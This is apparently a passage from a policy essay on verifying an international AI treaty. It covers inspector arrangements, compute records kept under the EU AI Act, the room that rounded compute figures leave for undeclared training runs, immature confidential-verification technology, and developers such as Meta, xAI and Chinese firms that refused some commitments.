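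A treaty could also use inspectors from an international body or neutral countries. Baker and colleagues note that developers may find it easier to trust a third party not to steal information, but that such a body would take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. As one compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Under nuclear agreements, staff from the inspected side accompany inspectors throughout their visits, and AI developers could insist on the same.

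These arrangements would reduce the exposure, but nobody has tested them on an AI developer. An escort can keep an inspector out of the wrong room, but would find it much harder to judge whether answering an apparently innocent technical question would reveal something valuable. The objection therefore remains strong for anything that requires access to models, data or code. It is weaker for counting chips, because an inspector from a rival state would learn little that the state wasn't already trying to find out through satellites and intelligence agencies.

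### Records that stayed in the files

The table's most precise figures come from the EU's form, but the AI Office is not publicly known to have requested a completed one. Counting these records as disclosures would greatly exaggerate what developers have shown anyone.

Keeping the records still matters, because the developer has to collect information that might otherwise be scattered among several teams, and it knows that a regulator may request the file and that a thief might steal it. Erben and colleagues list the records that a check on compute would need: details of the clusters, utilisation, training time, the model's structure and the assumptions behind the estimate. A developer that follows the EU's form already has some of these, which a treaty could build on.

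A treaty might copy the arrangement by having developers keep their records on site and let inspectors test them there, instead of sending copies to an international headquarters that spy agencies would target. A trusted cluster on the developer's premises would work in much the same way. But the developer would have to let the inspector in, and records it has never released are no evidence that it would.

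### Rounded figures and raw logs

A developer may be willing to report that it used about 10^26 FLOP but refuse to show anyone the logs that would prove it. Unlike a rounded total, the logs could reveal failed experiments, interruptions and changes of plan, including work that the EU's rules let developers leave out of their compute figures.

Inspectors could not rely on the rounded figures alone. Suppose a developer records a training run as 3 × 10^6 H100 chip-days. Because that figure is rounded to one significant figure, it could mean anything from 2.5 million to 3.5 million chip-days. If inspectors knew that the cluster had worked for just under 3.5 million, the declared run might account for all of that time or leave almost a million chip-days unexplained. At 40 per cent of full speed, a million chip-days amount to about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore fill in the EU's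 form honestly and still have room for a second, undeclared run of more than three times the EU's threshold.

A developer's exposure could also grow during an inspection. If the findings were ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would let inspectors ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, and eventually demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the cluster's operation. A developer willing to answer questions might not accept those later demands.

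Confidential technology is the best answer to this objection. If a machine can test the logs and output only the result, the developer need not care how detailed they are. Scher and Thiergart's limits on communication between chips would remove the need for logs. A treaty could also set its threshold high enough that a small amount of unexplained chip time would not matter, although the amount it could safely ignore would shrink as developers learned to train capable models with less compute.

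But these methods are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research before use. Baker and colleagues found that one promising family of devices received $4.1 million in research grants in 2024, a tiny fraction of the cost of the clusters it would monitor. Until the technology is reliable, inspectors would have to either read sensitive logs themselves or accept more uncertainty. Current disclosures do not show that developers could bear the exposure of having inspectors read those logs.

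### The companies that refused

Companies that signed or filed were willing to do so, so studying only them doesn't show what other developers would tolerate. Meta rejected the EU's Code of Practice, xAI accepted only one chapter of it and sued California, and several leading Chinese developers signed nothing. Developers may also have avoided some exposure by keeping models for internal use, which would leave no refusal for outsiders to count.

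Partial compliance is a bigger problem for a treaty than for ordinary regulation. If eight of ten capable developers obey a domestic reporting rule, the regulator still learns about most of the industry. Under a treaty that limits training, the two that don't comply can still build the model the treaty was meant to prevent, which gives the other eight a reason to stop complying. The exposure that the least willing developer can bear therefore matters more than what the average developer can bear.

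The refusals were partial, however. Meta and xAI have published training-data summaries under the AI Act, and xAI agreed to send safety reports to the AI Office. Their behaviour suggests that they object to particular disclosures or rules more than to giving regulators any information at all. Including the two companies makes the record less encouraging, but it is still encouraging overall.

A treaty would also leave a reluctant company with fewer alternatives, because it would bind governments, which could deny the company chips, electricity or permission to operate. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries, so that a developer could not escape inspection by moving. That would work only if every country with enough chips joined or could not obtain more. China's participation matters most, and Chinese developers are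 missing from the EU's list of signatories.
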